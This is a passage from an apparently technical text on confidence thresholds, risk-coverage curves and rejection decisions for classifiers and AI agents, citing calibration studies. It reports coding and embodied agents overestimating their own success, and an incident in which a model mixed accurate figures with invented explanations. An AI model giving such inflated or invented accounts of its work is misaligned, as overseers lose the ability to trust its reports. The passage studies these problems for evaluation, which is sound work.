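Suppose the factory uses an agent to order spare parts. The agent reads the stock list, compares suppliers, drafts an order and sends it. It could decline the whole order before starting, stop before a single action such as a payment, or finish the draft and pass it to a person. Declining early saves work, but a finished draft gives more evidence about whether the job went well.

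Developers can calculate the whole curve from one run of each test job if a person only checks finished work. If a person can step in during a job, developers have to rerun or simulate the jobs for each threshold, as with the robots that learned from a teacher's help.

Scores for single steps can't simply be converted into a score for the whole job. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated on every step and still badly calibrated on whole jobs. Suppose each job has 20 steps and the agent is right on 95% of steps, as it claims. It completes 36% of jobs without a mistake if its mistakes are independent, but 95% if they all fall in the same 5% of jobs. In tests with four models, Lin and colleagues found that errors on different steps were related, so multiplying the step scores would not give a reliable estimate. Developers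 who want to accept or reject whole jobs should test the score against the outcomes of whole jobs.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest source of a confidence score is *stated confidence*, where developers ask the model how likely it is to be right. Two models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on 34 chart-reading questions, each in three versions. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%.

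Stated confidence also ranks answers better for some models than for others. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) advises against using it to decide when a model should abstain from questions about tables. Four of the five models tested stated an average confidence of 95% to 99%, which leaves little room to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

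Newer models don't always do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of question answering, the larger model of each generation had a better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a model gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

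Developers can instead measure *agreement between samples* by running the model several times and counting how often it reaches the same result. In the study of table questions, a score based on agreement improved the ranking for the other models but made it slightly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Measuring agreement is expensive for agents, because running a long job five times costs about five times as much as running it once. Some actions, such as payments, also can't be repeated just to check agreement. Repeated runs can also make the same mistake, as in the study of expert queues in the previous chapter.

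The third source is a *separate predictor* trained on records of the agent's successes and failures. It can use the job description alone, signals from inside the model, or the steps taken so far. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the whole run, since an agent's last action may look sound even if an earlier one was wrong. Developers need enough past jobs with known outcomes to train such a predictor, and may need records from new jobs when they change the agent.

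### The usable share of questions

*PredictaBoard* scores a language model together with a separate predictor of its mistakes. The predictor is given the question but not the answer, so it can reject a question before the model runs. Scoring the predictor alone would reward pairing it with a model that always fails, because such a model is perfectly predictable.

The main score is the largest share of questions that the pair can accept while keeping errors within 5%, 10% or 20%. To find it, developers use the minimum-accuracy method from the third chapter, requiring 95%, 90% or 80% accuracy, and subtract the resulting rejection rate from 1. For the ten lifts, this share is 70% with a 20% error limit and 40% with a limit of 10% or 5%.

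One study tested 492 pairs, each combining one of 41 language models with one of 12 simple predictors. The predictors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and tested on another part. Most performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The top pairs had a good usable share at a 20% tolerance, but it fell sharply at 10% and 5% and was almost zero at stricter tolerances.

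Most of that fall comes from weak predictors, which could not identify a large group of questions that the models answered with few mistakes. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so with a perfect ordering, it could have accepted 94% of them at a 20% tolerance and 79% at a 5% tolerance.

The best pair sometimes changed with the tolerance, so developers need to know their tolerance before they choose a pair. Usable shares were lower on a second set of questions, from a benchmark the predictors had not trained on, and different pairs did best. The models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but developers could use the same score for an agent by replacing questions with jobs.

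### Sixteen agents that audit medical records

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plots risk-coverage curves for 16 agent systems on 750 past medical cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then stated its confidence and gave one of four verdicts, two of which meant the question had no clear answer. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a clinician.

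The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They measured the combined accuracy of agent and clinician, as in the previous chapter, and assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. The target was 76%. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Accuracy with no rejection | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy on the most confident half | Share reviewed to reach the target |
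|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 79.8% | 33.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12. With so few systems, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, but developers can't assume that the more accurate agent is better at identifying its own failures. The area under the risk-coverage curve did follow accuracy closely, and the next chapter explains why.

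Every system was right on more than half of the cases, so a perfect confidence ranking would have made the most confident half 100% accurate. The best systems reached only 83.7% on that half. No system reached 90% accuracy on accepted cases at any rejection rate the researchers observed, so a hospital that required 90% could not have used any of these thresholds.

Some systems also had few thresholds to choose from. The Gemini models gave a confidence of 100% on up to 73% of cases. When 73% of a model's cases are tied at the top, a threshold can reject either at most 27% of cases or all of them. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician.

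Choosing at random among tied cases, as described in the third chapter, would help here. Gemini-3.1-Pro was right on about 74.5% of the cases where it reported 100% confidence. If it accepted a random selection of these, amounting to 58% of all cases, and clinicians reviewed the other 42%, the combined accuracy would be about 81%, the target used for choosing a threshold. Coarse scores also explain why Qwen-3.7-Plus needed more review than MiniMax-M3 despite ranking its cases better. Qwen's nearest suitable threshold gave a combined accuracy of 87%, well above the target.

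Chatrath and colleagues required 81% instead of 76%, adding a margin of five percentage points to allow for results that were partly luck. They then tested each threshold on the held-out cases, and it passed if they could be 95% confident that the combined accuracy was at least 76%. Over the range of targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with the margin and 46% without it. GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target even with the margin, because its combined accuracy was 76.2% but the lower confidence bound was 72.5%.

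These results assume that clinicians are right on 90% of the cases they receive, but the researchers did not test any clinicians. Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass if clinicians were right on only 68% of those cases, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right on 81%. The assumption also affects the stricter targets. At a target of 85%, every system needed clinicians to review more than 90% of cases, because the margin raised the required accuracy to 90% when the threshold was chosen. No agent was right 90% of the time on the cases it kept, so accepting almost any case would have brought overall accuracy below the requirement.

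### Can agents recognise their own failures?

Coding agents have had similar trouble ranking their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The copy could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC afterwards, when told to look for bugs |
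|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The weak ranking of tasks is a larger problem for the curve than overconfidence, which developers could offset by setting a higher threshold. Telling the second copy to look for bugs made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates more realistic, but it lowered them almost equally for working code (11 points) and faulty code (12 points), so the order of the tasks, and therefore the curve, hardly improved. The other two models' estimates fell more for faulty code than for working code, which would improve the curve, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

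Estimates made during the work were no better on the whole. In 97% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell as the work went on, by similar amounts whether the task later succeeded or failed. With a fixed threshold, the agent would have rejected more and more tasks as it worked without getting much better at choosing which ones to reject.

More recent models are still overconfident in some settings. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) studied agents that act in an environment. All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after a task than before it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy after the task was between 9% and 35%. Judging the outcome afterwards may have helped more here than in the coding study because the agents could observe the results of their actions, while the coding models could not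 run the finished code.

Training can improve the scores. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state at each step the chance that the whole job would succeed. The training rewarded confidence that matched the final outcome. Across three simulated environments, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

Much of this could come from how far the job had progressed, presumably because failing runs last longer. A formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output had a higher AUROC than the trained model in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained scores still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, so they contained some other information. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline using only the step number. Developers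 should therefore include such a baseline when they draw the curve for an agent's steps.

The trained agent's score was better for identifying difficult jobs than for distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same job. It is therefore more useful for deciding which jobs to hand over at the start than for deciding when to abandon an attempt and try again.

A single score also can't show which part of a result is wrong. Sánchez describes an incident from real use in which the model Fable 5 mixed accurate figures with invented explanations. Anyone who receives such a report needs to check its claims against the sources, even if the report passed the threshold.

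### Executing, asking or refusing

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) applies a threshold to each action an agent proposes. A small language model checks the action, then lets the agent execute it, asks the user to confirm it, or refuses it. Asking and refusing are both rejections, but they suit different actions. A large payment may need only the user's approval, while sending private data to an outsider should be refused even if the agent claims to have permission.

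Safety Sentry gives each of the three choices a probability. If refusing is the most likely choice, it refuses, whatever the threshold. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least the threshold. If the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, q is 0.67. The agent may then go ahead at a threshold of 0.65, but must ask at 0.68.

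Chen and colleagues measure two kinds of mistake. The *over-ask rate* is the share of actions suitable for execution on which the system asks anyway. The *under-ask rate* is the share of actions that need a question but which the system executes. Raising the threshold increases the first and reduces the second. The researchers mark three operating points:

- The autonomous point has a low threshold and an over-ask rate of at most 5%.
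- The balanced point has the smallest sum of the two rates. Its threshold is 0.68, with an over-ask rate of 5.05% and an under-ask rate of 4.96%.
- The conservative point has a high threshold and an under-ask rate of at most 5%.

The 5% limits hardly distinguish these points, because the balanced point already meets the conservative limit and would also have met the autonomous limit with one fewer unnecessary question. A company that wants a noticeably more cautious agent would need a stricter limit, such as an under-ask rate of 1%.

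Developers need to know the mix of actions to convert the two rates into a point on an accuracy versus rejection curve. In the test, the agent should have executed 38% of actions, asked a question about 34% and refused 28%. Given these shares and the system's overall accuracy, the calculated rejection rate at the balanced point is 60% to 65%, and 4% to 10% of the executed actions are ones the agent should not have carried out alone.

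Everyday work probably contains a higher share of routine actions. If 95 actions in 100 were routine and the other five needed a question, the same rates would produce about five necessary questions and five unnecessary ones. With that many unnecessary questions, users might start approving requests without reading them.

Chen and colleagues found the threshold of 0.68 by trying different values on the test data, which they treat as a post hoc analysis. They separately chose a threshold of 0.65 on development data and checked it on new data. Only the second procedure gives held-out results, so it is the one to follow before deployment. The two thresholds are close, which suggests that the choice did not depend heavily on the particular test actions.

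The threshold that best balanced the two error rates differed much more between services. It was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a customer support system. Chen and colleagues connect the higher thresholds with higher risk, but the balanced point weights the two error rates equally on every service, however much harm a mistake would do. A company that considers a leaked password worse than an unnecessary question would have to raise the threshold further.

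Error rates also changed with the information the agent had and the service it was using. With the threshold fixed at 0.68, the researchers tested 100 examples where the right decision depended on notes about the user's preferences. When they made the notes contradictory or outdated, the over-ask rate rose from 10% to 16% and the under-ask rate from 6% to 12%. On an email service not used in training, the rates were 16.5% and 7.7%. The services were working copies filled with invented data, so a company would need to test its own threshold on the actions its agents propose.

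## When does the curve mislead?

Engineers can choose a poor risk threshold from a correctly drawn accuracy versus rejection curve because the curve gives every task the same weight. A rare defect counts as much as a common part, an injury as much as a scratch, and one step of a job as much as a whole job. A larger test reduces sampling noise but doesn't change this weighting. Reducing the curve to a single number creates a separate problem.

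### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many systems often summarise each curve by an area, usually the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). This is the average error rate on accepted tasks over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the ten lifts, the engineers calculate the error rate with one lift accepted, then with two, and so on up to ten, and average the results to get 0.128. The same robot would get 0.065 with a perfect ordering and about 0.30 with a random ordering.

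This area depends on both how often the robot succeeds and how well its scores rank the lifts. A second robot that succeeds at 95% of lifts but scores them at random has an area of about 0.05. That is better than the first robot's area would be even if it ranked its lifts perfectly, although the second robot's scores are useless for deciding which lifts to reject. This is why the area closely followed accuracy in the previous chapter's study of medical-record agents.

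Some researchers subtract the area for a perfect ordering to try to measure only the quality of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the result still depends on accuracy, and that the area gives too much weight to confident failures with or without the subtraction. If the robot's most confident lift fails, the error rate is 100% when it accepts only that lift, and still high when it accepts two or three. In a test with 1,000 tasks, a failure at the very top of the ranking adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle.

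Their alternative divides accepted failures by the number of all tasks, which they call the *generalised risk*. At r = 0.3, the robot accepts seven lifts and fails at one, so the generalised risk is 1/10, or 0.1, while the error rate on accepted lifts is 1/7. The area under this curve, the AUGRC, is the average share of tasks that the robot both accepts and fails. A failure at the top now adds only twice as much as one in the middle. If a is the accuracy with no rejection, then

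AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For the ten lifts, the AUROC, which measures only the ranking, is 17/21. The first term, which measures ranking mistakes, is 0.04. The second term, which would remain even with a perfect ordering, is 0.045. The total is 0.085, whereas a random ordering would give 0.15.

The two areas can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose two robots each fail three of their ten lifts. Robot A fails its most confident lift and its two least confident ones, while robot B fails its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident.

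| | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Robot B | 0.57 | 0.197 | 0.135 |

Robot A drops fewer bins than robot B if the factory accepts six to nine lifts, but more if it accepts four or fewer. The older area measure ranks B higher because A failed once with high confidence.

Traub and colleagues found such a case in a set of small photographs, where the older area gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. Four of the other method's 446 failures caused the early peaks in its error curve. That method's most confident failures were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so a few bad labels may have decided the comparison. Switching to the new area changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets.

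The older area is still useful in some cases. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps a version of it because the study focuses mainly on low coverage, where the new area gives errors less weight. The two measures ranked its methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. The new area also adds nothing when comparing two scores for the same robot. As *One Score, Two Decisions* points out, accuracy is then equal, so the AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as the AUROC.

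### Why an area can't select a threshold

Neither area helps the factory choose a rejection rate, because each averages over all the rates, including ones nobody would use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures how often a classifier misses critical cases. One method in the paper had a good area because it did well at coverages of 50% to 70%, but it was worse than its rival at 80%. A hospital that wanted 80% coverage and chose by area would have picked the wrong method.

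The generalised risk curve alone doesn't determine which rejection rate to use either, because it is lowest when the robot rejects everything. Traub and colleagues therefore recommend using the area under the curve when developing methods, and fixed thresholds when judging a particular application. Where some rejection rates are irrelevant, they suggest taking the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

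In *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) had already proposed measuring the area over only part of the curve, from no rejection to the point where the rejection rate equals the system's failure rate. A perfect ordering would have removed every failure by then. The image classifiers ViT and Swin had excess areas of 0.025 and 0.041 over the whole curve, but both had 0.0065 over this shorter range, so nearly all of ViT's advantage lay at rejection rates above about 16%.

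Ao and colleagues also propose a "Trust Index", the accuracy at the end of that range. For the ten lifts, the index is 0.86, the accuracy at r = 0.3. This is easier to interpret than an area, but the robot's failure rate determines the rejection rate at which engineers measure it. A factory that needs r = 0.6 because drops are expensive should compare systems at that rate instead.

### Rare outcomes

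Accuracy can rise while a system gets worse at detecting what people need it to find. Suppose a factory camera system inspects 1,000 gears, 20 of which are cracked, and engineers let it decline to classify the 200 gears it is least certain about.

| | No rejection | 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked gears among those accepted | 20 | 4 |
| Cracked gears found | 15 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
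| Accuracy | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 60% | 50% |
| Recall | 75% | 25% |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of cracked gears that the system finds. Accuracy improves because almost all the remaining gears are sound and easy to recognise.

In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) propose replacing accuracy with precision or recall, calculated on the cases accepted at each threshold. The horizontal axis stays the same. One of their tests used urine measurements from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. At strict thresholds, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. When the classifier accepted at least 80% of cases, precision stayed close to accuracy, but the recall curve already had a different shape. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could have chosen a strict threshold that made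 the classifier worse at recognising cancer among the cases it accepted.

The new curves can also mislead, because they too leave out the rejected cases. In the gear example, the system sent 16 cracked gears to a person. If the person finds them all, the factory misses 3 of its 20 cracked gears instead of 5, so rejection helped even though recall fell from 75% to 25%. Recall can also be misleadingly high. A system that rejects 19 cracked gears and finds the last one has a recall of 100%, however many of the other 19 the person misses.

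Engineers should therefore also plot the share of all cracked gears that the system accepts and misses. In the example, this share falls from 25% to 15%. They can add the person's mistakes to this share.

### Failures that do unequal harm

An ordinary curve counts a scratched box and an injured person as one failure each. The engineers can distinguish them by giving each outcome a loss and plotting the total or average loss against the rejection rate. Suppose a successful lift has a loss of 0, a rejected lift 1, a scratched box 1.5 and an injury 30. The table shows the total loss for the ten lifts in three cases that have the same accuracy and differ only in the harm done by each failure.

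| Rejection rate | All three failures scratch a box | The least confident failure injures someone | The most confident failure injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.1 | **4** | **4** | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

The best rate is 0.1 in the first two cases and 0.6 in the third. A loss of 30 is far too low for a real injury, but any larger loss would lead to the same choices.

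Condessa and colleagues consider a stated cost function the ideal measure, and they offer other measures for when nobody can design one. One of these, *classification quality*, is the share of decisions that are correct, meaning successes accepted and failures rejected. For the ten lifts, it peaks at 0.8, at both r = 0.1 and r = 0.3. The two values tie because the measure counts both kinds of correct decision equally, which amounts to setting the penalty C from the third chapter to 1. Using it therefore still involves a judgement about harm, and that judgement is the same for every failure.

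When the harm from failure varies between tasks, the robot should not reject tasks in order of confidence. Suppose a lift over a walkway has a 95% chance of success, but a failure would injure someone, with a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the robot should reject the lift. An ordinary lift with a 70% chance of success and a loss of 1.5 on failure has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so the robot should attempt it. A threshold on confidence alone would reject the ordinary lift first.

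Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, apply this idea to language models. Each of their 15,000 questions has its own cost L for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and refusing an answerable question costs C_R points, normally 2. The model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(L − C_R) / (1 + L).

With C_R = 0, this is the break-even formula from the third chapter. For an answerable question with L = 14.56, the cost assigned to one question about treating hand tremors, the model should be at least 81% sure before answering. If L is below 2, it should always answer, because refusing costs more than being wrong.

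Lei and colleagues plot average points against coverage and measure the area under that curve. They prove that accuracy and the AURC can't distinguish two systems whose failures occupy the same places in the ranking but differ in harm, as in the table above. Weighting each failure by its harm isn't enough to fix the AURC, because the measure must also include the value of a success. Suppose one question has a 10% chance of a correct answer and an error would do 0.1 units of harm, while another has a 90% chance and an error would do 1 unit. The expected harms are 0.09 and 0.10, so minimizing the weighted area would mean accepting the first question before the second, although the system will probably get the first one wrong.

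In tests of 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the better utility score, 0.82 against 0.73. Half of the questions had no proper answer and called for a refusal, and Gemini refused 92% of those while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. Much of Gemini's lead in utility could therefore remain even if every mistake were treated as equally harmful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harm.

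The weak point of any loss curve is the source of its loss values. Lei and colleagues had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where a failure would matter most and least. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 people. The two rankings agree reasonably well on which failures are worse, but they don't establish how many times worse, which the threshold depends on. Asking a model to weigh the consequences itself is also unreliable. Instructing models to do this raised one model's utility score from 0.61 to 0.75 and left another's almost unchanged.

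Serious harm may also be missing from the test. If nobody was hurt in 1,000 test lifts, a curve of recorded losses includes no loss from injuries. The engineers can instead assign losses by situation, for example by treating any bin dropped over a walkway as a possible injury.

### Differences between groups

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls for some groups. Jones and colleagues found that their hair-colour classifier became less accurate on its worst group as it rejected more cases. Their other data sets show a subtler problem. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

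To check whether this was unavoidable, they calculated what would happen if a classifier gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but distributed them without regard to group. The worst group would have done better than it did with the real classifiers. In one of the data sets, classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in X-rays can learn to rely on the chest tubes used to treat it. They then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, which matters because these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

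Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), rejecting uncertain cases improved overall performance on an income prediction task, but the share of positive cases that the classifier missed still differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups. The largest gap was between white men and Black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that an institution could cite uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

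Groups can also differ in how often the system rejects them. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three models that classify photographs by comparing them with written descriptions. One data set shows land and water birds, some on the wrong background. The confidence score was the gap between the two highest class scores, and the threshold was meant to accept 80% of images. The acceptance rate for the least accepted group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average.

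Using the highest class score alone reduced this difference to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second data set, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one model, the change was no better than adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out rejections by making them less informative. A score that treats groups more equally on one set of tasks may therefore fail on another, and engineers need to check coverage and errors together.

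Jones and colleagues found that training a classifier to be about equally accurate on every group largely solved the problem, since rejection then helped every group. This requires group labels in the training data. Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, with groups based on subject and difficulty. When the mix of questions changed, using a single threshold led to errors above the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, two models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on a set of science questions.

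In exchange, these models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder exam, the method either rejected everything or still let one group exceed the limit slightly. The system must also know which group each task belongs to. Even where engineers can't fix the problem, they can reveal it by drawing an accuracy curve and a coverage curve for each group.

### Jobs with many steps

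Suppose the factory robot carries out a delivery in 20 steps, and 99% of the steps it accepts succeed. If failures are independent and any failure spoils the delivery, only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of deliveries succeed. For 95% of deliveries to succeed, the robot needs 99.74% accuracy per step. On a curve that runs from 70% to 100%, the difference between 99% and 99.74% is barely visible. If failures are related, as they were for the software agents in the previous chapter, anywhere from 80% to 99% of deliveries could succeed at 99% accuracy per step.

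Rejections add up too. Suppose the robot rejects 2% of steps, independently, and is 99% accurate on the steps it accepts, and a rejection ends the delivery. This point looks attractive on the step curve, but the robot finishes only 55% of its deliveries. It stops partway through 30% and fails in the other 15%.

Stopping partway through a task can be dangerous. A robot that declines to lift a bin leaves it on the floor, while one that stops halfway may be holding it over a walkway. Suppose stopping before the lift has a loss of 1, stopping halfway has a loss of 10, and dropping the bin has a loss of 30. Before the lift, the robot should stop if its chance of failure is above 1/30, or about 3%. Halfway through, it should stop only if its chance of failing the rest of the job is above 10/30, or about 33%. A single threshold would be too lax at the start or too cautious in the middle. Giving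 the robot somewhere safe to put the bin down would reduce the loss from stopping halfway and allow a stricter threshold there.

A curve over steps is adequate when each step has value on its own, the robot can stop safely after any of them, and one step doesn't affect the next. Sorting 20 loose screws into boxes nearly meets these conditions. Engineers should plot whole missions when success depends on the final result, when early actions change later situations, or when an unfinished job does harm. The horizontal axis then shows the share of missions that the robot declines before starting, and the vertical axis shows the share of started missions that succeed. Missions that stop partway need a separate line or loss, since counting them as ordinary rejections would hide the danger.

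Testing whole missions takes no more robot time than testing single steps for the same evidence, even though 1,000 steps make only 50 missions. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of deliveries succeed, the robot must complete 59 independent deliveries without a failure, which takes 1,180 steps. Showing 99.74% accuracy per step takes almost the same number of steps without a failure, and the engineers would still have to assume that the steps are independent.
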